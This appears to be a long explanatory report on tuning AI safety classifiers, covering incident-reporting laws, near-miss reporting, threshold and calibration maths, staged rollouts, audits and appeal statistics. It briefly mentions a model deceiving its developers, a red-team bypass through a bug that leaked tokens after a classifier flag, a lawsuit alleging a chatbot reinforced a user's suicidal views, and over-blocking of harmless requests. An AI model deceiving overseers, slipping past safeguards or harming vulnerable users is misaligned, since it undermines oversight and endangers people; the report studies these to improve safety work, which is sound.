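This serious failure probably doesn't have to be reported. The state laws and the EU's definition both require harm, although the state laws make an exception when a model deceives its developer. The code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches doesn't apply either, because this was an ordinary software fault. Anthropic's contractor gap also appears to fall outside these definitions, because the company found no clear misuse.

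If someone uses the instructions to injure 60 people, the company has to report to all three states, and to the AI Office if the incident falls under EU law. If the attack injures only ten people, the state laws, read strictly, would not require a report, because their definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50. California's law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, so the company might argue that its model had only repeated a textbook.

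The answer also changes if the model caused the outage by deceiving the engineers. That could be reportable before anyone was hurt.

An outage may break the law even when it isn't reportable, because large developers have to follow their own published safety frameworks. If the company promised in its framework that the weapons classifier would check every answer, California's attorney general could seek a penalty for the outage. The attorney general might learn about it from an employee, since California and Illinois protect staff responsible for these risks if they report violations.

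**A death after an unread flag.** Over two evenings, a 26-year-old man tells the assistant that he intends to kill himself. The assistant shows him a crisis line, and a classifier flags the conversation. The case sits in the review queue for four days, and he dies on the third day.

None of the three states' frontier laws requires a report, because a single death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk and the company never lost control of its model. If the assistant counts as a companion chatbot, SB 243 requires the company to include the crisis referral in its yearly total, but not to report the death or the unread flag.

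If the man lived in France, the company might have to tell the AI Office within ten days of learning that its model was involved. The company would have to consider whether the conversation had contributed directly or indirectly to his death. The crisis line would be evidence that the assistant had tried to help, but other parts of the conversation might have made things worse.

In the United States, people may first learn about such a case from a lawsuit. Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* describes a suit by Kristie Carrier. Her daughter Alice died by suicide in Montreal in July 2025, more than a year after first mentioning suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. The suit alleges that the chatbot at first told Alice to seek help but later reinforced harmful views. Carrier wants the court to order independent safety audits and "hard stops" for conversations about self-harm. No court has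 tested the allegations.

The state laws would probably not have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooting either, because the model was neither out of control nor acting on its own.

### Canada's bill and the US Congress

Canada has not yet passed a law in response to Tumbler Ridge. The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. The bill would give companies that run chatbots a duty to act responsibly, with measures to reduce harmful content and procedures for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence (Karadeglija and Lee, 2026, *Ottawa Moves to Bar Kids Under 16 from Social Media, Regulate Chatbots*). A new Digital Safety Commission would oversee the rules.

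The bill was still before Parliament in late September (Bruno, 2026, *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*). Officials expected the bill to take about a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots, spurred by school shooting*. On that schedule, the regulator would be ready around the end of 2028, almost three years after the shooting.

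It is also unclear how much the bill would have changed in that case. Bruno describes a duty to interrupt some crisis conversations and direct the user to human help, along with public safety plans that show whether a company's measures work. Neither requires a company to tell the police about a dangerous user. Evan Light, who studies technology and privacy at the University of Toronto, told CNA that he was shocked by how underdeveloped the bill was.

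Congress could limit the incident reporting that US states require. No federal statute overrode state AI laws as of 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting.

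Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, now wants the federal rules to be a minimum, so that states could keep any rule that protects people better. States could probably keep a 72-hour deadline if the federal deadline were 15 days, but it would be harder to compare a short deadline for a narrow set of incidents with a longer deadline for a broader set.

Each state can already let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report.

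### Should companies have to report near misses?

The six-hour outage was a near miss, a failure that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The best argument for reporting such failures is that catastrophes are too rare to learn from. Suppose the industry has 20 serious safeguard failures a year, and one in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe. A law that required reports only after catastrophes would produce about one report every 50 years. A law that covered near misses would produce 20 a year, and regulators might notice that several companies had made the same mistake.

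For decades, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others about unsafe situations, and the US aviation regulator has generally waived penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them promptly. AI companies would need similar protection, because a company that expects a fine for each failure has a reason not to look for failures. The law on child abuse material already creates a similar problem, since a service has to report what it finds but doesn't have to search.

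The main argument against a broad definition is that regulators would receive more reports than they could read. In the earlier example of an assistant with 10 million exchanges a day, the classifiers produced 5,095 flags a day, or about 1.9 million a year. If every flag had to be reported as a near miss, and each analyst could read 20 reports a day for 220 days a year, the regulator would need more than 420 analysts for that one company. Most of the reports would describe harmless conversations, and some of those would contain private information that nobody outside the company needed to see.

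Bruno makes a similar point about the police, who he thinks would be overwhelmed if companies reported every disturbing conversation. But he also wants companies to document serious failures and report whether their changes reduce harm.

A narrow rule could meet both concerns by covering failures of the safety system instead of users' requests. For example, it could require a company to report when a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons was off for more than an hour, or when harmful answers got through because it failed. The company wouldn't have to report the blocked nerve agent request. A report on a failure could give the cause, the duration, the number of people with access and the results of any later search, without including anyone's conversations.

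Such a rule would create little paperwork for a company that had only a few of these failures a year. It would create more for a company that had hundreds, but the regulator would have good reason to want to know about that many failures.

New York may be able to introduce something like this without a new law, because the State Senate gave the new office power to write rules and to consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. California would probably need to change its definition, though its law already encourages developers to report incidents that involve less powerful models.

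Other companies also need to learn from the reports, but all three states exempt incident reports from public records laws, which protects security details. Each state will instead publish anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because the definitions are so narrow, the first of these reports could be almost empty. Readers would then be unable to tell whether there were no serious failures that year or whether there were some but none met the definition.

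## How do reviewed incidents change a classifier's threshold?

When a reviewer closes a case, the company can pair the classifier's score with the reviewer's verdict, harmful or harmless. With enough of these pairs, it can check whether its thresholds are set correctly.

Suppose reviewers at Ruth's company read everything that the violence classifier flags in a trial of 250,000 exchanges. They read 5,000 cases:

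| Score | Cases reviewed | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or higher | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 0.65 to 0.80 | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 4,000 | 80 | 2% |

The company sets its blocking threshold at 0.80, so it blocks only the exchanges in the top band. Blocking the other two bands as well would stop 280 more harmful exchanges, but also 4,520 harmless ones.

### The cost rule

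The formula behind the forced safe paths applies here too. If *M* is the cost of missing a harmful item and *F* the cost of blocking a harmless one, letting an item through costs *pM* on average and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*F*, so the company should block when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed harm is 20 times as bad as a wrongful block, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. The company should then block the top two bands, which means lowering its threshold from 0.80 to 0.65. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1 per cent and the company should block all three. The total costs, counted in wrongful blocks, confirm this:

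| Threshold | Harmful let through | Harmless blocked | Cost if *M* = 20*F* | Cost if *M* = 99*F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 280 | 40 | 5,640 | 27,760 |
| 0.65 | 80 | 640 | 2,240 | 8,560 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 4,560 | 4,560 | 4,560 |

Under the rule, the system should still block people in the middle band, even though three in four of those blocked have done nothing wrong. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. The right cut-off also depends on the size of the payment. With Elkan's figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4 per cent, but a $100 payment only if it is above about 15 per cent. In a safety system, the cut-off depends on the severity level in the same way.

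Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A safety team could make this mistake by assigning a cost of 20 to each harm it misses and a benefit of 20 to each harm it stops. That counts the same harm twice and halves the cut-off from 4.8 to 2.4 per cent.

A single incident barely changes the shares in the table. Suppose an answer that scored 0.55 gets through and hurts someone. Adding it to the bottom band brings the total there to 81 harmful cases out of 4,001, which is still 2 per cent. But the incident may show that the company had underestimated the harm. If the company raises *M* from 20 to 60 times *F*, the cut-off falls to 1.6 per cent, and it should block the bottom band too. A successful appeal from someone who lost a job over a wrongful block could also be a reason to raise *F*.

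### Why the scores need calibration

The rule needs a probability, and a classifier's raw score may not be one. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 10 per cent of the items it scores at 0.1 are harmful. The violence classifier is poorly calibrated, since only 2 per cent of the items it scores between 0.50 and 0.65 are harmful. If engineers treated its scores as probabilities and set the threshold at 0.048, they would block everything in that band and a lot of harmless content below it.

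One common cause is that developers often train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, while harmful exchanges are rare in live traffic. Elkan shows how to correct for this, and the correction is easiest to follow in odds. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is harmful. If half the training examples were harmful but only one live exchange in 500 is, the company divides those odds by 499. This gives about 0.018 to 1, or a 1.8 per cent chance of harm. The correction works only if harmful items in live traffic resemble the harmful items in training, and harmless items resemble the harmless ones.

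A company can also use its reviewed cases to correct the scores directly. Temperature scaling divides each score's log-odds by one constant, which pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5. Isotonic regression fits a step function that converts each range of scores into the share of cases in that range that were harmful, and that never decreases as scores rise. The three bands above are a rough version of this.

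The usual measure of calibration can hide large errors in bins that hold few items. It sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin. Only 2 per cent of the exchanges in the trial scored 0.50 or higher. If those scores were wrong by 50 percentage points, they would add just one point to the average. The company should therefore check calibration near the threshold, where errors change decisions.

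The company also needs to review enough cases in the bottom band. If reviewers had read only 50 cases there and found one harmful, the share would still be 2 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be from 0.05 to 10.6 per cent. That range includes the 4.8 per cent cut-off, so the company couldn't tell whether to block. With 80 harmful cases in 4,000, the range is about 1.6 to 2.5 per cent.

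More cases also allow narrower score bands. Suppose 500 of the 4,000 scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and 40 of those, or 8 per cent, were harmful. With *M* at 20 times *F*, the threshold should then fall further, to 0.60. Ruth's first message, which scored 0.62, would have been blocked instead of just flagged.

### Adding human review

A company can also hold an item for a person to review. Let *R* be the loss from a review, including the user's wait, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right.

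Review is cheaper than letting the item through when *R* < *pM*, and cheaper than blocking it when *R* < (1 − *p*)*F*. The items worth reviewing are therefore those for which:

*R* / *M* < *p* < 1 − *R* / *F*

Suppose a review costs half as much as a wrongful block. With *M* at 20 times *F*, the review range runs from 2.5 to 50 per cent. The company blocks the top band of scores, reviews the middle one and lets the bottom one through, which lowers the total cost from 2,240 to 2,040. With *M* at 99 times *F*, the review range starts at 0.5 per cent, so reviewers read 4,800 cases and the total cost falls from 4,560 to 2,440.

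If the expense of a review outweighs the harm of a wrongful block, the company would do better to block everything doubtful, and the review band disappears. This is often true when a blocked user gets a decent answer from a fallback model. For example, there is little reason to pay a reviewer to decide whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 should explain a lab result.

Reviewers' mistakes shrink the band quickly. If they miss 20 per cent of harmful items, the band in the first example runs from about 3 to 10 per cent instead of 2.5 to 50. Items with scores in the middle range, where 25 per cent are harmful, should now be blocked automatically. A company with tired reviewers may therefore need a lower blocking threshold as well as more staff.

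A review band can also send every case to a person if the classifier's confidence is uninformative. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested rules for deciding when to pass support tickets to a person. Thresholds chosen from labelled cases reduced the modelled cost for all four classifiers trained for the task. A fixed break-even rule, applied to language models that had only been prompted, sent every ticket to a person in seven set-ups. This kept bad guesses from becoming automatic decisions, but no tickets were classified automatically.

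Better scores make it possible to review only some cases. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested ResponseGuard, a classifier that checks a model's answers. When the classifier sent on the half of cases with the least certain scores, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2 to 5.5 per cent. Half of all cases is far too many for human reviewers at a large company, so most of those cases would have to go to a second automated check, as in Anthropic's cascades.

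### Other ways to choose a threshold

Many teams avoid quantifying harm. They may instead set a limit on false positives and catch as much harmful content as they can within it, as Anthropic did in *Constitutional Classifiers*.

Choosing a budget still means judging how bad a missed harm is compared with a wrongful interruption. *AERIC* (2026), a monitor that reads a model's internal state while the model writes, was calibrated with budgets of 5 and 10 per cent. On answers from the Qwen3-8B model, it caught 77 per cent of harmful answers within 16 tokens with the smaller budget and 90 per cent with the larger. If the same rates held in the trial at Ruth's company, with one harmful exchange in 500, the larger budget would interrupt about 13,000 more harmless answers to catch 66 more harmful ones. That is worth doing only if a missed harm is at least 195 times as bad as a wrongful interruption.

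Another method is the Youden index, which is recall minus the false positive rate. The team picks the threshold where the index is highest. To calculate it for the trial, suppose a random sample suggests that another 60 harmful exchanges scored below 0.50, for a total of 500:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 32% | 0.02% | 0.32 |
| 0.65 | 72% | 0.26% | 0.72 |
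| 0.50 | 88% | 1.83% | 0.86 |

With a false positive budget of 0.5 per cent, the company would choose a threshold of 0.65. The Youden index is highest at 0.50, because it gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false positives. Harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones 499 to 1, so this weighting treats a missed harm as 499 times as bad as a wrongful block. Few teams that use the index would choose that ratio deliberately, and it changes with the proportion of exchanges that are harmful.

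After a bad incident, a company may want to set the threshold low enough to catch every harmful item it knows about. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, call this a pessimistic threshold and compare it with the Youden threshold. They built a statistical model of how three classifiers represent toxic prompts internally, then calculated what share of the modelled representations would score above each threshold. For a classifier based on BERT, a small older language model, this certified share was 55 per cent at the Youden threshold and 100 per cent at the pessimistic one.

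But a stricter test in the same paper found gaps in all three classifiers at both thresholds, so catching every known example didn't guarantee catching the rest. The dataset also had 10,000 harmful prompts but only 100 harmless ones, too few to show how much ordinary traffic the lower threshold would block. A pessimistic threshold is also set by a single item, so if a reviewer wrongly marks a harmless message that scored 0.08 as harmful, the threshold drops to 0.08.

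One threshold rarely suits every kind of content. *PGuard* (2026), a safety system from Alibaba, has separate thresholds for each category of harm, for users' prompts and the model's answers, and for text with and without images. With 29 categories, that could mean more than 100 thresholds, and each needs its own reviewed cases.

False positives also add up across categories, because PGuard flags an item if any category exceeds its threshold. If each of 29 categories wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless items, and the errors were independent, the system would flag nearly 3 per cent. In tests, versions of PGuard stopped 3.7 to 5.1 per cent of harmless prompts on average. A company that limits false positives should therefore set the limit for the whole system first and then divide it among the categories.

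### When the scores leave no room to tune

All these methods assume that moving the threshold slightly will change the results slightly. That assumption fails if the classifier gives almost everything the same few scores.

In July 2026, Na compared ResponseGuard, which gives a score in one step, with a guard that first writes out its reasoning, typically in about 238 tokens. Nearly all of the reasoning guard's scores (99.8 per cent) were at zero or one, so in this extreme case, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would change almost nothing. When Na limited false positives to 1 per cent, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

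The result comes from one reasoning guard and one family of tests, and Na designed the rival system. ResponseGuard's advantage was that a team could adjust it. Its scores were smoother, but it was also imprecise. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5 per cent of harmless answers as they streamed.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the problem in phishing and spam classifiers. The study aimed for at most 1 per cent false positives and compared the usual approach, a threshold chosen on a validation set, with conformal calibration. The conformal method scores 2,000 emails known to be legitimate, then acts on a new email only if no more than 19 of those 2,000 scored at least as high.

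| Classifier | Distinct scores | Usual threshold: false positives | Usual threshold: recall | Conformal: false positives | Conformal: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are old models now, but any model asked for a probability may tend toward round numbers. Claude, for example, never gave a score between 0.3 and 0.7. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression didn't change either model's results, because neither method can separate emails that share a score.

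The conformal method met the target every time, but GPT-4o then missed nearly half of the unwanted emails. No threshold on its scores came close to 1 per cent, so the method had to use a much stricter one. In a separate test with some randomness in GPT-4o's answers, averaging three runs instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and recall from 28.5 to 73.2 per cent, while false positives stayed at about 0.5 per cent. A company can therefore get finer scores by running the classifier several times, but this costs several times as much.

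The conformal guarantee also holds only while new legitimate emails resemble the 2,000 used to set the threshold. It covers false positives but doesn't cover harmful emails the classifier misses.

### When moving the threshold isn't enough

A threshold only separates higher-scoring answers from lower-scoring ones. Ruth's blocked answer scored 0.86. If a real stalker's answer scored 0.84, any threshold high enough to release Ruth's answer would also release the stalker's. To block only the stalker's, the company has to change how the classifier scores the answers.

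Reviewers usually start with the written policy. If the rule is "don't reveal when a threatened person leaves home", the classifier correctly blocked Ruth, and the rule needs an exception for serving court papers. If the exception already exists, the classifier needs more examples of it. Reviewers should record whether the rule or the classifier needs fixing, because a plain "false positive" label would send both problems to the same engineer.

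Anthropic trains its classifiers from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what is permitted and forbidden. The 2025 version for chemical weapons, for example, permitted explaining high-school chemistry and forbade purifying restricted chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how a language model writes prompts and answers for each category, which software then translates and rephrases to add variety. Changing a rule therefore produces new training data. The researchers found the permitted categories essential for limiting mistaken blocks.

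### The Fable 5 biology update

Anthropic used this process on Fable 5's biology classifier in the summer of 2026. It had launched the model with a broad version of the classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but biology students could expect a fallback on almost every question.

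A higher threshold would have let through some of those students, but also some of the people the classifier was meant to stop, because legitimate and dangerous biology can look alike. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback, and made new training data from the revised constitution. The retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by 85 per cent.

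The update mainly helps students, healthcare professionals, and people who want to understand symptoms or lab results. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so in August the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

That drop could come with very different amounts of missed harm. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 fallbacks, of which 100 were on dangerous requests. After an 85 per cent drop, 1,500 fallbacks remain. These could include all 100 dangerous requests or only 40 of them.

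Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published later, in September, describes the figure more narrowly. It says the safeguards fire 85 per cent less often "for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". If that is what the tests measured, the result is good evidence of fewer false positives on simple questions, but it doesn't show how the safeguards perform on advanced ones, where missing a harmful request would matter most.

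To measure missed harm, Anthropic could run both versions on the same set of dangerous requests and publish the recall of each. It could also have experts read a large sample of the live requests that the old version blocked and the new one allows. In the example, the new version releases 8,500 requests. If experts read 300 and found nothing dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 85 requests. To be reasonably sure that no more than ten were dangerous, they would have to read about 2,550 and again find nothing.

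A reported drop in false positives can also mislead if the policy has changed. Anthropic says the cybersecurity safeguards it changed in September "block 60% fewer false positives", partly because Fable 5.1 may now look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Some of the blocks that disappeared were therefore correct under the old policy. To show that its classifier has improved, a company should score both versions against the same policy.

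Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card shows the cost rule working in the other direction. Because the new model is better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its cyber classifiers, which still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5. A more capable model makes each missed request more dangerous, so *M* rises and the threshold should fall, even if the users and the classifier stay the same.

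### How to release a change safely

A new classifier needs a new threshold. Bista and colleagues recommend a strict order: finish the classifier, freeze it, score a fresh set of harmless examples, calculate the threshold from those scores, and only then deploy the classifier. If Ruth's company retrained its violence classifier but kept the old threshold of 0.65, that threshold would be based on the old classifier's mistakes.

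No company has published a full procedure for the remaining steps, but a sensible one would begin with replay, in which engineers run the old and new versions on stored cases and read every case where they disagree. The company should decide beforehand what the new version must achieve, such as catching every confirmed critical case and at least 98 per cent of the other harmful cases that the old one caught. Stored cases are an imperfect test because most were stored only after the old classifier flagged them.

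The next step is a shadow deployment, like the one Anthropic used for its probe. It measures how often the new version would block current users, without blocking any of them. Because no one is blocked, it can't show how users would react to a block, for example by repeatedly rephrasing the question.

The company then rolls out the new threshold in stages, perhaps to 1 per cent of accounts, then 10, then everyone. It should assign each account to one version, because otherwise the same request could be blocked on one attempt and answered on the next. In September, Anthropic similarly applied a change that makes Claude's abilities harder to copy to new API accounts first, to limit disruption for existing customers.

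A small rollout reveals false positives much faster than missed harm. If Ruth's company handles a million exchanges a day, a 1 per cent rollout covers 10,000, of which about 20 are harmful. A jump in false positives from 0.5 to 1 per cent would add 50 wrongful blocks on the first day, which engineers would notice. A fall in recall from 80 to 60 per cent would reduce the number of harmful exchanges caught each day from 16 to 12, which could easily be chance. The company would need about a week to be fairly confident that something was wrong, so it should test recall thoroughly before the rollout starts.

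Testers should also check what reaches the user, because the system can fail to block an answer that the classifier scored correctly. During the red-teaming for *Constitutional Classifiers*, one participant seemed to have broken through the safeguards completely. The cause was a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

If the rollout goes badly, the company needs to be able to roll back within minutes. It should store the old classifier, its policy and its thresholds as one package, because restoring only the classifier would create an untested combination. Rolling back doesn't recall answers users have already received, so the company should also run the old version over the exchanges from the rollout and review anything that version would have blocked.

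Finally, someone has to write down why the change happened. Suppose Ruth's company lowered its threshold to 0.65 after the trial and then retrained the classifier to allow help with court papers. Its record might look like this:

```json
{
  "change_id": "chg_0412",
  "date": "2027-01-18",
  "old": {"classifier": "violence-14", "policy": "2026-10", "block_at": 0.65},
  "new": {"classifier": "violence-15", "policy": "2027-01", "block_at": 0.71},
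  "reason": "Policy now allows help with serving court papers",
  "evidence": ["replay_88", "shadow_31"],
  "expected": "30% fewer wrongful blocks, recall unchanged",
  "stop_if": "a confirmed critical case is missed, or blocks double in an hour",
  "approved_by": "staff_207"
}
```

The `expected` field is the easiest to leave out and probably the most useful later. If engineers expected blocks to fall by 30 per cent and they fall by 70, the record shows that the classifier is doing something the engineers didn't predict, even though the company might see the larger drop as good news.

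An emergency may justify changing a threshold before the replay. If reviewers discover that the system is answering questions about nerve agents, the company should lower the relevant threshold immediately, because a few hours of extra false positives would do much less harm than letting the system keep answering. A change that loosens a safeguard can almost always wait for the full procedure.

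## Why can incident data mislead the people who tune the classifier?

In the trial at Ruth's company, reviewers read everything that the violence classifier had flagged and found 440 harmful exchanges. Counting only those, a threshold of 0.50 had a recall of 100 per cent. A random sample then suggested that another 60 harmful exchanges had scored below 0.50, which lowered the estimated recall to 88 per cent.

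Most incident logs have no such sample. Reviewers mainly read what the classifier flags, so they can label a false positive as a mistake. A false negative produces no flag and usually no case, so nobody labels it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes people can see. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medicine has a similar problem, because only selected patients get the definitive test.

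A longer log doesn't help, because ten times as many cases would contain ten times as many false positives and still very few false negatives. Engineers would keep finding reasons to raise the threshold and few reasons to lower it. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here too. Many of these corrections give extra weight to cases that resemble the missing ones, but the log has no such cases if the classifier has never flagged that kind of harmful request.

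### What a random audit finds

The most direct remedy is to read some unflagged exchanges. Suppose an assistant handles a million exchanges. The classifier flags 10,000, and reviewers find that 500 of those are harmful. They then read a random 1 per cent of the other 990,000 (9,900 exchanges) and find three harmful ones.

Each of the three stands for about 100 exchanges, so the classifier missed about 300. Its recall is 500 out of 800, or about 63 per cent.

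But another random sample could easily have contained one harmful exchange, or six. With only three found, the number of misses could plausibly be from about 60 to 880, which puts recall between 36 and 89 per cent. If engineers raised the classifier's recall to 75 per cent, the next audit would find two harmful exchanges on average instead of three, a difference too small to show whether the change had worked.

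### Reading more near the threshold

Harmful exchanges that the classifier misses may often score just below the threshold. The company can therefore read a larger share of those and a smaller share of the rest. Here is one way to divide the same 9,900 reads, with a flagging threshold of 0.50:

| Score | Exchanges | Read | Each find counts for | Harmful found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
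| 0.40 to 0.50 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| Below 0.40 | 980,000 | 7,900 | 124 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is still 300 misses, but the range for recall narrows to roughly 39 to 69 per cent. Without the weights in the fourth column, 60 misses found in 9,900 reads would suggest 6,000 misses in total and a recall of 8 per cent.

The top of the recall range drops by 20 points because finding 60 harmful exchanges near the threshold gives a fairly precise estimate of the misses there. The bottom barely moves because, even though none of the 7,900 low-scoring exchanges read were harmful, there could still be about 450 harmful ones among the 980,000. If the company moved another 7,000 reads from the lower group to the upper one, the lower group could contain about 4,000 harmful exchanges, and recall could be as low as 10 per cent.

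Pinterest has used this method every day for over a year to estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company, when sampling, favours items that many people saw and that a safety model scored as risky, then reweights the results. In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as when Pinterest sampled by views alone. In a simulation, moderate use of the risk scores made the range of the estimate about 46 per cent narrower, but relying on them much more heavily made the range almost three times as wide as it was with moderate use.

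Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a related method at Amazon. They grouped the items in each dataset, mainly by features such as an image's brightness. Within each group, they favoured items whose scores suggested the model might be wrong, then reweighted the results. For an image classifier that was wrong about 1 per cent of the time, 100 labels gave an estimate about as accurate as 900 random ones. The gain depends on how well the scores predict the model's mistakes. On a small breast cancer dataset, weighted sampling without the groups did slightly worse than random sampling.

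The hardest misses to find are harmful exchanges that the classifier gives a low score, such as 0.02. The company can look for them by scoring the same traffic with a different model and sampling the exchanges where the two scores differ most.

### What 42,000 successful appeals measure

Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is an overturn rate of 10.6 per cent. Anthropic's earlier reports give much lower rates:

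| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

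The owners of about 11 million of the accounts banned in early 2026 never appealed, and they may differ from those who did, so we can't conclude that 10.6 per cent of all the bans were mistakes. Someone who runs a thousand throwaway accounts may just open more, while a student who lost an account by mistake has a good reason to appeal. But some people with a strong case may switch to another assistant instead of appealing. There would be 11,000 more mistakes if 0.1 per cent of the unappealed bans were wrong, and 110,000 if 1 per cent were.

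An experiment on Reddit found that the appeal form can change who appeals. In *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023), some banned users of a community with 29 million members had to answer extra questions before a moderator would see their appeal. About 70 per cent gave up, yet moderators granted roughly as many appeals as in the group without the questions. If moderators had been granting 10 of every 100 appeals, they would now grant 10 of every 30 they read, and the overturn rate would rise from 10 to 33 per cent without any change in the bans.

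The overturn rate doesn't measure a classifier's accuracy either. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service and for signing up from an unsupported country. Some investigations rely on evidence other than what people wrote. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that the company traced campaigns to copy Claude's abilities through IP addresses, request metadata and other clues. If a traveller wins an appeal by proving that they live in a supported country, the reversal doesn't show that the violence classifier made a mistake, because it played no part in the ban.

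Anthropic doesn't break down the bans or the appeals by reason. The overturn rate more than tripled while bans rose almost eightfold, which could mean that the company made more mistakes, banned a large group for one faulty reason, or reviewed appeals more generously.

Successful appeals can still provide a minimum count of mistakes. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, point out that a platform admits a mistake when it reverses a decision on the original evidence, regardless of who chose to appeal. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3 per cent of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 out of a million. It has broken its promise unless more than 36 per cent of those reversals were made for reasons other than a mistake, such as goodwill.

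For Anthropic, this minimum would be 42,000 out of 11.4 million, or 0.37 per cent. Even that figure is uncertain, because some of the overturned bans may date from 2025. Agarwal and colleagues say a platform has to match each reversal to the group of decisions it came from.

A company could measure the error rate by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of all bans without knowing who had appealed. If 60 of 3,000 were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 1.5 and 2.6 per cent. The company should do this separately for each reason for a ban.

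### Who complains and who doesn't

Users have a reason to complain when the system blocks a harmless request, but not when it lets a dangerous one through, because they got what they wanted. Dobi and colleagues found that on Pinterest, the measured amount of violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Reports may be an even weaker guide for AI assistants, because usually only one person sees a chat.

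Persistent users also distort complaint counts. If 100 nurses each complain once about blocked questions on drug doses, and one man complains 300 times about a blocked joke, the joke will rank first in a chart of complaints. The company should count the people who complain instead. It can use complaints to discover kinds of mistakes, and a random sample to estimate how common each kind is.

Confirmed reports of missed harm give a minimum count of the classifier's misses, just as successful appeals do for wrongful blocks. If users report 40 harmful answers that the system let through and reviewers confirm them all, the classifier missed at least 40.

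### When reviewers disagree

All these methods depend on reviewers' labels, which can be inconsistent. In Turan's test, agreement between pairs of the three AI reviewers ranged from 0.42 to 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their majority verdict matched Turan's own label for 74 per cent of the actions.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports a much larger test, which compared an AI labeller with human labels on 1.25 million comments under news articles. The Haiku model flagged 65 per cent of the comments that people had labelled toxic and 19 per cent of the others, giving an agreement score of only 0.25. Neither test measured agreement between people reviewing AI chats, which could be higher or lower. Dobi and colleagues, however, report that at Pinterest the majority verdict of three human reviewers differed measurably from a single reviewer's.

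A few wrong labels can badly distort an audit for rare harm. If reviewers wrongly mark just 0.1 per cent of harmless exchanges as harmful, the random audit of 9,900 exchanges adds about ten false finds to the three real ones. The company would then estimate 1,300 misses instead of 300, and a recall of 28 per cent instead of 63. A second reviewer should check every find, which takes little time because there are so few.

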